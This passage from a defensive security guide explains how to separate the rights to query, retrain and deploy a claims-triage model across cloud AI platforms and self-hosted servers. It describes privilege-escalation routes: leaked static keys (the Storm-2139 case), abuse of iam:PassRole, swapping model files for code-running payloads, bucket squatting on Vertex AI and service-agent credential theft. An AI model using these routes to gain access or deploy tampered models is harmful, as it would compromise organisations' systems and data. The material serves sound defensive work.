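The single-use check gives the insurer some chance of noticing. If the application has already exchanged the identity token, her copy no longer works. If she exchanges it first, the application's own attempt fails and is recorded in the authentication history.

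To respond to such a theft at Anthropic, an administrator must archive every rule that points to the service account, and then the account itself. This prevents new tokens, but neither the instructions for this procedure nor Anthropic's *Archive Service Account* states whether existing tokens stop working, so it is safer to assume that they last until they expire. Claude also presents tokens to a customer's own systems, and Anthropic's *token reference* states that nobody can revoke these early. After an administrator removes the connection to a gateway, a token already issued can work for up to ten more minutes.

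OpenAI's *Codex federation rule reference*, which covers its coding agent, states that disabling a rule or a provider cancels the tokens issued through it, while an ordinary edit leaves them valid until they expire. An administrator who responds to a theft by tightening the rule therefore leaves the stolen token working, possibly for an hour. For its general API, OpenAI states only that each request must still pass the normal checks on the project and the service account. This suggests that disabling the account would stop the token, but OpenAI does not promise that it will. An organisation can check by issuing a token to a test account, disabling the account, and sending a request every ten seconds until one fails.

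### Removing static keys

Static keys remain the easiest way to lose control of a model endpoint. In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft accused a group it later named Storm-2139 of stealing access to AI services. Microsoft alleges that members collected customers' credentials that were exposed in public places and used them to get into accounts for generative AI services, including its own Azure OpenAI service. They then allegedly altered what the services would do and sold access to other people, with instructions for making harmful content such as sexual images of celebrities. The method takes little skill, because anyone who finds a static key in public code can use it. A token that lasts ten minutes would very probably expire before a stranger found it.

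Microsoft explains that Azure roles apply only when a caller authenticates through Entra ID, and that a key gives full access without any role restrictions. If an administrator removed every role from an application, the application's key would still work. The role assignments would look correct to an auditor, and the problem would be found only if someone sent a test request with the key of an application that has no role. A user's OpenAI key is more limited, because both the key's permissions and the user's project role must allow a request. If her role does not include fine-tuning, she can't start a fine-tuning job with any key of her own.

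Microsoft recommends replacing an Azure key with a managed identity, which Azure creates and manages for the application. The administrator assigns the identity a role that allows queries, and the developer changes the code to request tokens through Microsoft's library. The old key continues to work until somebody disables or replaces it, so it still matters who can read it until then.

Partway through such a change, a team can believe it has stopped using keys while its application still relies on one. Anthropic's library looks for credentials in a fixed order and uses the first it finds, and it checks the ANTHROPIC_API_KEY setting before the federation settings. Anthropic warns that a leftover key silently takes precedence, so the application works and nobody sees an error. The team can detect the mistake with Anthropic's command "ant auth status", which shows which credential the library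 is using, or by checking the authentication history, which will contain no exchanges from the application.

Codex, by contrast, chooses federation over any key if either of its two federation settings is present, so an incomplete set-up produces an error instead of quietly falling back to a key. This is less convenient during a migration but more secure, because somebody has to fix the error before the application can run.

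Anthropic lets keys and federation work side by side, so an organisation can move one application at a time. The recommended order is:

1. Set up federation and leave the old key in place.
2. Check which credential the application is using. At this stage it should still be the key.
3. Remove the key from every place that supplies it to the application, then check again.
4. Delete the key in Anthropic's console.

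The old key still needs to be deleted after the third step, even though the application is by then using federation. Removing the key from the application's settings does not disable it, and copies may survive in old scripts, in chat messages and on former employees' laptops. Deletion also reveals any forgotten application that still depends on the key, because that application stops working, so it is better done on a weekday morning than on a Friday evening.

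### Rules and scopes that allow too much

Federation can also give the wrong program access if a rule's conditions are too loose. Suppose the insurer keeps its software in 40 code repositories, and an automated job in one of them needs to query Claude. GitHub, which hosts the repositories, issues each job an identity token whose subject begins with the names of the organisation and the repository. A rule that accepts any subject beginning with the insurer's name would let jobs in all 40 repositories act as the same service account. Anyone who could edit a job in any of the other 39 could then send queries to Claude at the insurer's expense, and the log would record them under the wrong program.

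The platforms block only the broadest rules. Anthropic rejects any rule that accepts every subject, checks only the token's intended recipient, or contains a condition that is always true, according to its *Rules*. The insurer's 40-repository rule would pass these checks. *Integrate with Anthropic Workload Identity Federation*, a guide from the makers of the identity provider authentik, warns that a broad subject condition can let more tokens act as the service account than its owner intended. OpenAI recommends that a rule for GitHub match something specific, such as a repository, a workflow file or a protected environment.

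Rules that are too broad are likely to be common, because they cause no errors. A rule that is too narrow makes the application fail, and an engineer may well respond by shortening the condition until the error disappears, which can leave the rule too broad. The administrator can look for unfamiliar subjects in the authentication history, but this finds only misuse that has already happened. A better check is to request a token from a job that should not get one and confirm that Anthropic refuses.

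Even a precise rule may grant more access than the application needs. Anthropic's default scope, workspace:developer, gives a federated token the same access as a workspace API key. Besides sending queries, the token's holder can use stored files, skills (reusable instructions and resources for Claude) and managed agents. Replacing a key with federation but keeping the default scope therefore makes the credential shorter-lived and easier to trace without reducing what it can do. Similarly, if an administrator leaves the permissions blank in an OpenAI mapping, the token can do everything the service account can.

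The insurer's application only needs to send letters and read summaries, so the administrator should choose workspace:inference, which allows little more than that. She can test the scope by using the application's token to list stored files. The request should fail with error 403 (forbidden). If it succeeds, the scope is too wide. Anthropic does not currently offer finer scopes, such as read-only access to files.

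### Direct connections or a shared gateway

Many organisations put a gateway between their applications and the model provider. This is a shared program that receives all the queries, checks who sent them and passes them on with its own credential. The applications never hold a credential for the model provider, and the organisation can apply its limits and keep its records in one place. OpenRouter's *workload identity federation* describes a commercial gateway that offers many companies' models and accepts identity tokens from customers' own identity providers, so applications can reach it without a static key.

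A gateway saves the most work when there are many applications and several model providers. Thirty applications that each use four providers need 120 direct connections (30 × 4), but only 34 through a gateway (30 + 4). Three applications that use one model need three direct connections, or four through a gateway, so a gateway would not save the insurer any work.

But a gateway also concentrates risk. Its credential must allow everything that any of the applications may do, so anyone who steals it gets all of that access. If the gateway fails, every application loses access to the model, which at the insurer would stop all 200,000 daily queries.

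The model provider also sees only one identity, as it does with a shared key, so it cannot tell which application is collecting answers to copy the model. A gateway can prevent much of this by using a different service account at the provider for each application, but the administrator then has to set up the separate accounts and rules she had hoped to avoid.

A gateway controls access only if nobody can bypass it. The model endpoint must refuse requests from every other source, and administrators must revoke any old static keys. Otherwise an application with a leftover key can query the model directly, and the gateway's records will give no sign that a query is missing. To test this, someone should send requests straight to the endpoint from an application's own machine, using each credential the application holds, and confirm that they all fail.

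Direct connections with a separate service account for each application are the better choice for the insurer, because it has only three applications and one triage model. If it later had dozens of applications and bought models from several companies, a gateway would probably be worth the added risk, provided the gateway kept the applications' identities separate.

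## Turning the three rights into roles

Once the identity provider has established who is making a request, that person's or program's roles determine what they may do. None of the big platforms has a permission called "query", "retrain" or "deploy". Google's list includes several hundred permissions, and an administrator has to work out which ones make up each right before assigning the rights to different people.

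### The permissions on four platforms

Google and Microsoft have recently renamed parts of their platforms, which makes old instructions harder to follow. The Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform now includes the features of Google's Vertex AI, according to ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment*, and Reworked reports that all future Vertex AI services will come through it. The permission names in Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* still begin with "aiplatform". Microsoft has renamed the roles in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Azure AI User, for example, is now Foundry User. The role IDs have not changed, and Microsoft advises using them in scripts while the new names roll out.

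The table gives the names in use in mid-2026. Those for SageMaker come from AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon SageMaker*.

| | Amazon SageMaker | Microsoft Foundry | Google Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) | OpenAI platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query right | `sagemaker:InvokeEndpoint` | Data-plane permissions in a project | `aiplatform.endpoints.predict` | Model capabilities (request); Responses API (write) |
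| Retraining right | `sagemaker:CreateTrainingJob` with `iam:PassRole` | Data-plane and control-plane permissions together | `aiplatform.tuningJobs.create` or `aiplatform.customJobs.create`, with several others | Fine-tuning (write), usually with Files (write) |
| Deployment right | `sagemaker:UpdateModelPackage`, `CreateEndpoint`, `UpdateEndpoint`, `UpdateEndpointWeightsAndCapacities` | Control-plane permission to manage models | `aiplatform.endpoints.deploy`, `aiplatform.endpoints.update` | No separate permission; Prompts (write) covers stored prompts |
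| Supplied role or policy that combines them | `SageMakerStudioProjectRoleMachineLearningPolicy` | Foundry Owner | `roles/aiplatform.user` | Project member; organisation reader |

Some of these labels are misleading. AWS classes InvokeEndpoint as a "Read" action, presumably because a query changes nothing. An administrator who grants someone every Read action just to let them view settings therefore also gives them the query right. The weights in UpdateEndpointWeightsAndCapacities are shares of traffic, although the name suggests a way to add machines. Changing them can send every query to a different model version on the same endpoint, so the action belongs to the deployment right.

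On Google's platform, the permissions for these rights overlap. Google Cloud's *Access control* lists the permissions a person needs to tune a model, including aiplatform.endpoints.deploy, so an administrator who builds a "tuner" role from that list also grants the right to deploy. The best remedy is probably to have data scientists tune models in a separate Google Cloud project, because a role granted on one project doesn't apply to endpoints in another. In the same list, the permissions for datasets also cover prompts saved in Google's studio, so someone who maintains training data may also be able to edit a saved prompt.

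OpenAI has no separate deployment permission. A program that uses OpenAI's interface names a model in each request, so whoever can edit that name in the program's settings decides which model answers. If the insurer's triage model ran on OpenAI's platform, the deployment right would largely depend on access to the insurer's own code repository, where OpenAI's roles have no effect. The main exception is a prompt stored with OpenAI, because anyone with write permission for prompts may be able to change the answers of an application that uses it.

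### Supplied roles that combine the rights

Every platform supplies ready-made roles, and an administrator in a hurry will use them. They suit a data scientist who needs to train, deploy and query a prototype in one afternoon. On a model that handles real claims, the same roles undo the separation between those three rights.

Despite its name, OpenAI's organisation reader role lets a user send queries, upload files, create fine-tuning jobs and write prompts, according to the company's table of permissions. Because it is an organisation-level role, it applies to every project, including any used for production. The project member role gives the same four abilities within one project. Only the project viewer role is limited to reading fine-tuning jobs and prompts, and it doesn't let a user send queries.

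Custom roles solve most of this. OpenAI suggests one called Model Engineer, which can query, handle files and fine-tune but cannot write prompts. However, custom roles cannot include some permissions, including the one for batch jobs (large sets of queries that run in the background). An employee who needs to create batch jobs must therefore have a preset role, and every preset role that can create them can also create fine-tuning jobs.

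Foundry Owner is the only built-in role in Foundry that, on its own, lets someone both fine-tune a model and deploy the result. Microsoft says that fine-tuning needs both data-plane and control-plane permissions, and that deploying a fine-tuned model is a control-plane permission. As an alternative, it suggests combining Foundry User for the data plane with Foundry Account Owner for the control plane. This leaves it unclear whether someone with only Foundry User can start a fine-tuning job, so an administrator should check with a test account.

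Microsoft also describes three levels of isolation. An organisation that wants no isolation can make everybody a Foundry Owner. Under full isolation, administrators get Foundry Account Owner, project managers get Foundry Project Manager, and developers get Foundry User on their project with read access to the wider resource. Developers then build with models that someone else has deployed. A Foundry Account Owner can weaken this separation by assigning herself the Foundry User role.

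Vendors can also add permissions to the roles they supply. In the older Azure OpenAI service, the Cognitive Services OpenAI Contributor role now lets its holder query, fine-tune and deploy models. Microsoft notes that in autumn 2023 it added the permission to create and edit deployments. People who already held the role presumably gained the deployment right then, without anyone at their own organisation granting it. Microsoft now advises against using the Cognitive Services roles for Foundry, but old assignments may well still be in place.

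Google's roles/aiplatform.user role lets its holder query endpoints, start tuning jobs, and deploy or replace models. It doesn't allow changing who has access to an endpoint, which the admin role does. The viewer role allows looking at an endpoint but not querying it. An administrator who finds that an application can't query a model with the viewer role might reasonably try the user role next, but this would also let an application that only needs to query the model replace it. Google recommends a custom role with only the aiplatform.endpoints.predict permission, assigned to the application's service account on one endpoint.

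On AWS, SageMaker Studio creates a role for the users of each project and attaches a policy that AWS maintains, *SageMakerStudioProjectRoleMachineLearningPolicy*. Version 10 of the policy, from July 2025, allows CreateTrainingJob, CreateEndpoint, UpdateModelPackage, UpdateEndpoint and InvokeEndpoint, so a project user can train a model version, approve it, deploy it and query it.

The policy does confine all this to one project. Each endpoint or training job carries a project label that must match the label on the user's role, and the policy does not let users change these labels. The insurer could keep its data scientists away from the live endpoint by putting it in a project that only the release engineers can use. The release engineers could still start training jobs there, so they would need a narrower policy.

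*Permissions*, an older AWS page of sample policies, gives the data scientist's notebook the rights to both train and deploy, with one policy for starting training jobs and another for creating a model and deploying an endpoint. AWS warns readers to modify and test the samples, but some organisations probably copied them unchanged.

### Why adding a role cannot remove a right

An administrator who discovers that a data scientist has too much access may try to fix it by assigning a stricter role. On a platform that adds up roles, this does nothing. If a user *u* holds the roles r₁ to rⱼ, her permissions are the union of what they grant:

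permissions(*u*) = P(r₁) ∪ P(r₂) ∪ … ∪ P(rⱼ)

Another role adds another set to the union, which can make the total larger or leave it unchanged but can never make it smaller.

Suppose one of the insurer's data scientists is a project member on OpenAI's platform, and the administrator wants to stop her from editing prompts. The administrator creates a role called "Trainer, no prompts", which contains only the permissions for fine-tuning and files, and assigns it to her. The data scientist can still edit prompts because she also keeps the project member role. The administrator has to remove that role from the data scientist and from any group she belongs to. Restricting her API key wouldn't be enough either, because a project member can manage her own keys and could create one with wider permissions.

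The notActions field in an Azure custom role removes actions from what that role grants, but it doesn't forbid them. If a role grants every action on a resource and lists deployment under notActions, its holder can still deploy if another of her roles allows it. Inherited roles cause the same problem. Microsoft notes that an Owner or Contributor role on a whole subscription takes priority over the narrower Azure OpenAI roles assigned at lower levels.

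AWS policies can contain an explicit denial, which overrides every permission that the same person gets elsewhere. The denial applies only to the actions it names, so if AWS later introduced another way to change what an endpoint serves, an old denial would not cover it. It is safer to grant as few permissions as possible and use a denial as a safeguard in case somebody grants too many.

### Model servers an organisation runs itself

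A self-hosted model server may have no user roles. NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, for example, is designed to run behind a gateway that decides who may send requests. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* describes a server that handles only trusted requests and is not directly exposed to an untrusted network.

Triton loads models from a folder called the model repository, and a setting called the model control mode determines when the models in service can change.

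| Mode | When models can change | Who can change what users receive |
|---|---|---|
| none (the default) | When the server starts | Anyone who can write to the folder, at the next restart |
| poll | When the server notices a change in the folder | Anyone who can write to the folder |
| explicit | When somebody sends a request to load or unload a model | Anyone who can send that request, which can carry the model's files with it |

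The default is the safest choice, and NVIDIA recommends it unless the organisation needs to change models while the server is running. Even with the default, write access to the folder is in effect a delayed right to deploy, because the server loads changed models when it restarts, and servers restart for many ordinary reasons. Write access can also give control of the server, because some of Triton's backends (the components that run models) execute code from the folder with the server process's access, and Triton doesn't isolate that code. The organisation should therefore run the server under an account with few privileges and let only the release process write to the folder.

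In explicit mode, the same Triton server receives both queries and requests to load models. Triton can require a shared secret for some kinds of request. NVIDIA's *Inference Protocols and APIs*, which labels this feature as beta, gives the example of one set of credentials for queries and another for loading and unloading models. HTTP and gRPC are both on by default, and each has its own option for restricting access, so an engineer who restricts only HTTP leaves model loading open over gRPC. The secret is also effectively a static key, so Triton cannot identify which release engineer used it, whereas a gateway that checks each person's identity can.

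vLLM, a popular open-source server for language models, raises a similar problem with adapters. It can load a new adapter while running, but only if its operator has set VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING to true. The requests to load adapters go to the same address as the queries and accept the same API key. With the setting on, every application that can query the model can therefore change it. Leaving the setting off, or blocking those requests at the gateway, keeps the two rights apart.

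MLflow, an open-source model registry, affects deployment less directly, through aliases such as "champion" that a team can assign to model versions. A server that loads "champion" gets whichever version the alias points to, so moving the alias changes the model in service, at the latest when the server next loads the model. The open-source MLflow server has traditionally required no login unless its operator turns authentication on, so anyone who could reach it over the network could move the alias.

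AWS also runs MLflow for its customers. The policy it supplies for Studio projects lets every project user move aliases. For the newer MLflow apps, AWS's list of SageMaker actions includes one broad permission, CallMlflowAppApi, to call MLflow's interfaces. Administrators should check whether they can narrow this permission before giving it to anyone who only needs to read the registry.

The simplest check for any of these servers is to try loading a model or adapter, or moving an alias, on a test copy with an application's own credentials. If the attempt succeeds, the application holds the deployment right.

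### Two rules for separating roles

Separation of duties is easier to maintain when a program can check it. The simpler of two standard rules counts roles. The organisation lists a set *R* of conflicting roles and chooses a number *n*, and no user may hold *n* or more of the roles in *R*:

|roles(*u*) ∩ *R*| < *n* for every user *u*

The insurer treats application, trainer, approver and deployer as conflicting roles and sets *n* to 2, so no user, including a service account, may hold more than one of them. A short script can check the rule one account at a time.

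This rule is weak because it is based only on the roles' names, not the permissions they contain. If the insurer used Google's roles/aiplatform.user as its trainer role, all four data scientists would pass because each would hold only one role in the set, yet each could retrain and deploy the model alone.

The stronger rule counts people and looks at their permissions. Let *P* be the set of permissions that a task needs. No group of fewer than *k* users may jointly hold every permission in *P*:

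for every group *G* with fewer than *k* members, *P* ⊄ the union of permissions(*u*) over all *u* in *G*

The insurer's *P* contains the three permissions needed to put a new version into service: train, approve and deploy. If *k* = 2, no single person may hold all three, and if *k* = 3, no two people may hold all three between them.

The simpler rule guarantees the stronger one if each of the *m* permissions in *P* belongs to a different role in *R* and no other role grants any of them. A user who holds fewer than *n* of those roles then has at most *n* − 1 of the permissions, so the task takes at least *m* ÷ (*n* − 1) people, rounded up. At the insurer, that is 3 ÷ 1 = 3 people. If the insurer set *n* to 3 and let people hold two of the roles, the minimum would be 3 ÷ 2, which rounds up to 2.

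Supplied roles usually break the condition, so an organisation that uses them has to check the stronger rule directly, which can take a lot of computation. *On Mutually Exclusive Roles and Separation-of-Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, 2007) proves that this check is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The paper shows that the role-counting rule is quick to check, but that working out whether a set of such rules guarantees the stronger rule is also coNP-complete. With *k* = 5, a company with 500 staff would have about 2.6 billion groups of four to examine if it tried them all.

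This result shouldn't discourage a model owner, because the list of permissions is short. The check depends only on which permissions in *P* each person holds, and three permissions allow only seven combinations (2³ − 1), leaving aside people who hold none. The company can therefore sort its 500 staff into at most seven types and, for *k* = 3, check each type alone and each pair of types. That takes at most 28 checks, compared with 124,750 to check every pair of people.

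Filling in the permissions correctly is much harder. A check of granted permissions would pass the insurer's platform administrator, even though she can assign herself all three. The set *P* can also be wrong. If a deployer can point the endpoint at an unapproved file, the task doesn't need the approve permission, and two people can complete it.

### The insurer's roles

Until now, the insurer's two release engineers have both approved model versions and put them into service. To split the deployment right, the insurer makes two claims managers, who had no access to the model before, responsible for approval. Split between them, the 240 changes a year would take each manager about 40 hours, at 20 minutes per change. A claims manager can judge whether the right claims go to a human, though she may need help reading an evaluation report.

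| Role | Holders | What they may do | Main permissions on SageMaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Three service accounts | Send claims and read the answers | `InvokeEndpoint`, on the triage endpoint only |
| Trainer | Four data scientists | Start, watch and stop training jobs | `CreateTrainingJob`, `DescribeTrainingJob`, `StopTrainingJob`, `iam:PassRole` |
| Approver | Two claims managers | Read evaluations; approve or reject changes | `DescribeModelPackage`, `UpdateModelPackage` |
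| Deployer | Two release engineers | Put approved changes into service | `CreateModel`, `CreateEndpointConfig`, `UpdateEndpoint`, `UpdateEndpointWeightsAndCapacities`, `iam:PassRole` |

Going by the permissions granted, it now takes three people to put a doctored model into service, and 16 groups of three could do it (4 × 2 × 2). Before the split, two people were enough, and eight pairs could do it.

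This requires three changes to the insurer's set-up. First, the insurer must switch off the automatic deployment that AWS's project templates start when someone approves a version, or the approvers would also be deployers. Second, it needs a separate service account to register each finished model, because a request to register a version on SageMaker can also mark it as approved. The trainers must not be able to edit the program that uses that account. Third, because UpdateModelPackage covers only model versions, the approvers need an equivalent permission for the 188 changes a year to prompts, filters and thresholds, wherever the insurer keeps those settings, perhaps in its code repository.

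This is the trainers' policy in full, with an invented account number and invented names:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "RunTriageTraining",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "sagemaker:CreateTrainingJob",
        "sagemaker:DescribeTrainingJob",
        "sagemaker:StopTrainingJob"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:sagemaker:eu-west-2:111122223333:training-job/triage-*"
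    },
    {
      "Sid": "UseOneServiceAccount",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "iam:PassRole",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/triage-training",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {
          "iam:PassedToService": "sagemaker.amazonaws.com"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NeverApproveDeployOrQuery",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "sagemaker:CreateModelPackage",
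        "sagemaker:UpdateModelPackage",
        "sagemaker:CreateEndpoint*",
        "sagemaker:UpdateEndpoint*",
        "sagemaker:CreateInferenceComponent",
        "sagemaker:UpdateInferenceComponent*",
        "sagemaker:InvokeEndpoint*"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement lets a data scientist run training jobs whose names begin with "triage-". The second lets her run them under only one service account, triage-training, which has its own policy for reading claims data and writing the finished weights. Without that limit, she could choose a more powerful account. The asterisks in the third statement match any ending, so "UpdateEndpoint*" includes the action that shifts traffic between versions.

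AWS refuses any action that no policy allows, so the third statement usually has no effect. It matters if somebody adds a data scientist to a Studio project and her role there receives AWS's supplied policy. The insurer has to attach its own policy to that role too, because a denial affects only the identity it is attached to. The administrator can test the denial by attaching both policies to a test role and trying to update a test endpoint. AWS should refuse and report an explicit deny. AWS checks denials first, so if it reports only that no policy allows the action, the denial is not working.

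The role set needs some changes on the other platforms. On Google's, the applications get the predict-only role and the trainers work in a separate project. On OpenAI's, custom roles can separate querying from fine-tuning, but the insurer has to control deployment in its own repository. In Foundry, the deployers need a custom role, because Foundry Account Owner would let them assign themselves further access. Microsoft's sample custom role is a risky starting point because it includes permission to list the resource's keys, which give access regardless of role, although Microsoft describes it as allowing its holder only to build agents.

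## Finding indirect routes from one right to another

One of the insurer's four data scientists might be able to put a model into service alone, even though nobody in the role table holds more than one role, because people can use some permissions to obtain others. A script that counts roles would not detect this. For example, someone allowed to start a training job might be able to run it under a service account with far more access than she has. Someone allowed to write to a storage folder might be able to replace the model file that the endpoint loads next.

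### Calculating effective permissions

To find these routes, the administrator calculates each identity's effective permissions. She starts with the permissions it was granted, adds any others they let its holder obtain, and repeats this step on the larger set until there are no more to add.

Let X → Y stand for a route, meaning that anyone who holds all the permissions in X can obtain those in Y. If G(*u*) is the set of permissions granted to user *u*, then

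E₀(*u*) = G(*u*)

Eₙ₊₁(*u*) = Eₙ(*u*) ∪ every Y that has a route X → Y with X ⊆ Eₙ(*u*)

The set only grows and a platform has a finite number of permissions, so eventually a round adds nothing. The set at that point is E(*u*), and the separation rule should apply to E(*u*) rather than to the permissions in the role table.

Some routes work only if a colleague unknowingly completes them. For example, a doctored file in the release folder has no effect until a release engineer next deploys. The route still belongs in the calculation, because an engineer who doesn't know about the file can't object to it.

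For a rule about pairs of people, the administrator should pool the two sets of grants before working out which further rights they lead to. If key access is off on an Azure resource, and one employee can turn it on while another can list the keys, they can get a working key only by acting together. Pooling can also overstate what a pair can do. AWS requires the same account to hold both the permission to start a job and the permission to choose its service account, so two colleagues with one each could not combine them.

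The result depends on how complete the list of routes is. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing pathfinding.cloud* describes a catalogue of 65 ways to gain extra permissions on AWS. Every open-source tool that Datadog evaluated missed the same 27 (42 per cent). An administrator can start with such a tool but should add routes specific to her own models, such as write access to the folder of released weights.

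### Passing a role to a service

Many AWS services need a service account, which AWS calls a role. A user passes the role to the service, which can later assume it and act on the user's behalf. To pass the role, the user needs the iam:PassRole permission for that role.

On SageMaker, starting a training job and creating a model both require iam:PassRole, and AWS lists the same service, sagemaker.amazonaws.com, as the recipient of the role in both cases. The condition in the trainers' policy that lets them pass roles only to SageMaker therefore doesn't separate training from deployment. That separation depends on the line that names triage-training as the only role they may pass.

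If that line contained an asterisk instead, a data scientist could start a training job under the account that updates the endpoint and have her training script update it. The policy's explicit denial of UpdateEndpoint would not stop her, because it applies to her identity and the request would come from the job's. For this reason, AWS advises against using an asterisk with iam:PassRole in most cases.

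advancedweb.hu's *What is the iam:PassRole permission in AWS IAM* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that fits the calculation well: if an identity can pass a role, add the role's permissions to its effective set. AWS goes further and recommends that the roles users can pass should not grant more than the users already have. The insurer can't follow that advice strictly without giving its data scientists direct access to the claims data that triage-training reads, which would be worse. It is more useful to require that no role a trainer can pass carries any part of the deployment right.

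SageMaker can also run a job with network isolation, which stops the job's code from calling other AWS services. SageMaker itself still fetches the data and saves the weights. The administrator can require isolation with the condition sagemaker:NetworkIsolation, so the job's code can't use its service account to update an endpoint. However, some training scripts download software as they run, and these would fail.

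Role passing appears in the logs, and Elastic has a ready-made rule for detecting it, *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal*. The rule describes SageMaker creation rights combined with a broad iam:PassRole permission as a known way to gain privileges.

Limits on role passing do not cover machines that already have a role. In *Privilege escalation with SageMaker and there's more hiding in execution roles*, Grzelak recalls a method he found in 2016 on EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines. Someone who could stop a machine, change its settings and restart it could run code with the role it already had. SageMaker notebooks have a similar weakness. Hawkins and his IBM team stopped a notebook, attached a start-up script and restarted it, and the script ran with full control of the machine. The team needed administrative access to SageMaker, so the weakness matters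 mostly where someone has granted that access for convenience.

### Self-assigned roles and listed keys

In Microsoft Foundry, a Foundry Account Owner can assign herself the Foundry User role, so one round of the calculation adds every right she needs to fine-tune and deploy a model. Microsoft's "full access isolation" arrangement therefore separates administrators' duties only while they choose not to assign themselves that role.

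A custom role that allows managing models but not assigning roles closes this route for release engineers. It can't close the route for everyone, because someone has to assign roles. An alert whenever an account assigns a role to itself would at least make this hard to hide, though an administrator could avoid it by assigning the role to a second account of her own.

Keys create another route on Azure, because Azure doesn't check roles when a query is sent with a key. Microsoft's *Configuring RBAC for Azure OpenAI identities* lists the Cognitive Services Contributor role as unable to query a model with an Entra ID login, but able to view, copy and regenerate keys. Someone with this role can therefore copy a key and use it to send queries. An auditor who checked only the role's query permission would wrongly conclude that its holder can't query the model.

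In June 2026, Microsoft's sample custom role for building agents still included permission to list keys. Microsoft says a key gives "full access", which presumably means access to the data plane, since Azure's management interface requires an Entra ID login. If so, a key holder could query every model on the resource and perhaps start fine-tuning jobs, but could not deploy the results. An organisation that copies the sample should delete the line containing "listkeys".

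Azure also lets an administrator turn off key authentication for a whole resource with the disableLocalAuth setting. Every key then stops working, so permission to list keys no longer gives access to the resource. Any application that still relies on a key loses access too. Anyone who can edit the resource can turn keys back on, so the administrator should treat permission to edit and permission to list keys as an indirect route to access when one person holds both.

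### Files, approval flags and pipelines

Some permissions in effect let their holder deploy a model, even though they don't lead to any permission with "deploy" in its name. The simulated attacks Hawkins describes illustrate how little access each one requires.

| What the attackers did | Access they needed |
|---|---|
| Copied a registered SageMaker model | Read-only access to file storage and to SageMaker |
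| Replaced a registered model's files | Write access to file storage, read-only access to SageMaker |
| Ran code on a training machine | Write access to the repository that held the training code |
| Ran a script when a notebook started | Administrative access to SageMaker |

The team replaced the model by downloading its files, adding a command to a file that runs code when loaded, and uploading the result to the same place. When somebody deployed the model, the command ran and gave the team control of the endpoint's machine. The same method worked on Azure Machine Learning with an access token phished from a data scientist. Hawkins reports no change by AWS or Microsoft afterwards. There may have been little for them to fix, since the stolen accounts had permission to write those files.

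Released files are better kept in their own folder, which only the release process can write to, while training jobs write to a separate folder of candidates. Hiding the files' location would not help much. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI API Permissions* warns that a user who is denied permission to look up a resource's details may still be able to read them through SageMaker's search function. A digest check at release, covered in the next section, would catch a file that changed after its review.

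Hawkins supplies a log search for a single account that lists models, downloads a file and uploads a file within 24 hours. The search would miss a thief who already knew where the file was and skipped the listing.

The storage also has to belong to the organisation. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found a flaw in Google's Python library for its Vertex AI platform. When a customer uploaded a model without naming a storage bucket (a container for files), the library generated a predictable name for one and did not check who owned the bucket. An attacker could create that bucket first, wait for the upload, and swap the model in the short time before the customer deployed it. According to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026), the attacker needed no access to the victim's project, only its ID, which is often public. Google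 fixed the flaw in version 1.148.0 of the library, and Unit 42 saw no real attacks.

If approving a model in the registry triggers its release and an administrator can't switch that trigger off, the administrator can still control who may set a model's status to "approved". AWS provides a condition for this called sagemaker:ModelApprovalStatus. The insurer should apply it to the service account that registers finished models, so that the account can register a version only as pending.

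Routes through pipelines are easier to overlook. A SageMaker pipeline stores a series of steps, such as training, testing and releasing a model, and runs them under a role its creator passed to it. Creating or updating a pipeline requires iam:PassRole, but starting one doesn't. If the pipeline takes the location of the model file as a setting, whoever starts it can choose which model goes live.

Editing can be even more powerful. If a release pipeline loads its script from a code repository, anyone who can change the script can do whatever the pipeline's role allows, even without permission to update the pipeline or pass its role. X-Force Red used this kind of route in the repository attack. The team used a repository access token left on a file share to change a project file, and got control of a SageMaker machine when the training environment fetched and ran the new version. Such machines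 often hold credentials for other systems, so the calculation has to be repeated with the permissions those credentials grant.

An administrator can limit people to particular versions of a pipeline with the sagemaker:PipelineVersionId condition. This helps only if the script is also fixed, because a pinned pipeline that loads an editable script will run whatever the script contains at the time. The repository should therefore require everyone who can edit release code to get a second person's approval for their changes.

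### What Unit 42 reached on Vertex AI

On Google's platform, the same kind of route came from service agents, service accounts that Google creates so that its services can work in a customer's project. Google gives them permissions by default.

Unit 42's *ModeLeak* tested two routes on Vertex AI, in a project set up for the test (The Hacker News, 2024). The researchers began with a single permission, aiplatform.customJobs.create, which lets its holder run custom training code and is therefore part of the right to retrain models on Google's platform. They ran a training job containing a back door and took the credentials of the service agent the job ran under. These credentials let them read, write, create and delete all the project's storage buckets and access every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

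The researchers did not use this access to replace a live model. But if a customer kept its released model files in one of those buckets, a data scientist with the retraining right could probably have replaced the live model, and nothing in the customer's own role table would have looked unusual.

The other route began with deployment. The researchers altered a model so that it would open a connection to them, then deployed it to an endpoint. The model ran under a service account whose read-only permissions covered every other model deployed in the project, so the right to deploy one model let the researchers download them all. They also copied the adapters of fine-tuned language models, which Google's console did not let users export. Anyone who deployed a model from a public repository without checking it could have given its maker the same access.

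Unit 42 says Google fixed both issues but does not explain how. It recommends keeping test and production systems apart and letting very few people deploy models in a project that holds sensitive ones. If the insurer ever moves to Google, this is another reason to train in a separate project, where a training job's service agent would have no default access to the live model's storage.

The 2024 fixes did not remove the general problem. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) started with Google's read-only Vertex AI Viewer role in a project that used Ray, a system for spreading computing work over several machines. Google's console showed viewers a link that opened a command line with full control of the main machine. There they took the credentials of the custom-code service agent, the same kind that Unit 42 had used, which let them read and write storage buckets and BigQuery data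 but not change anyone's permissions. Google told them that the service was "working as intended", so as of January 2026 it had not promised a fix.

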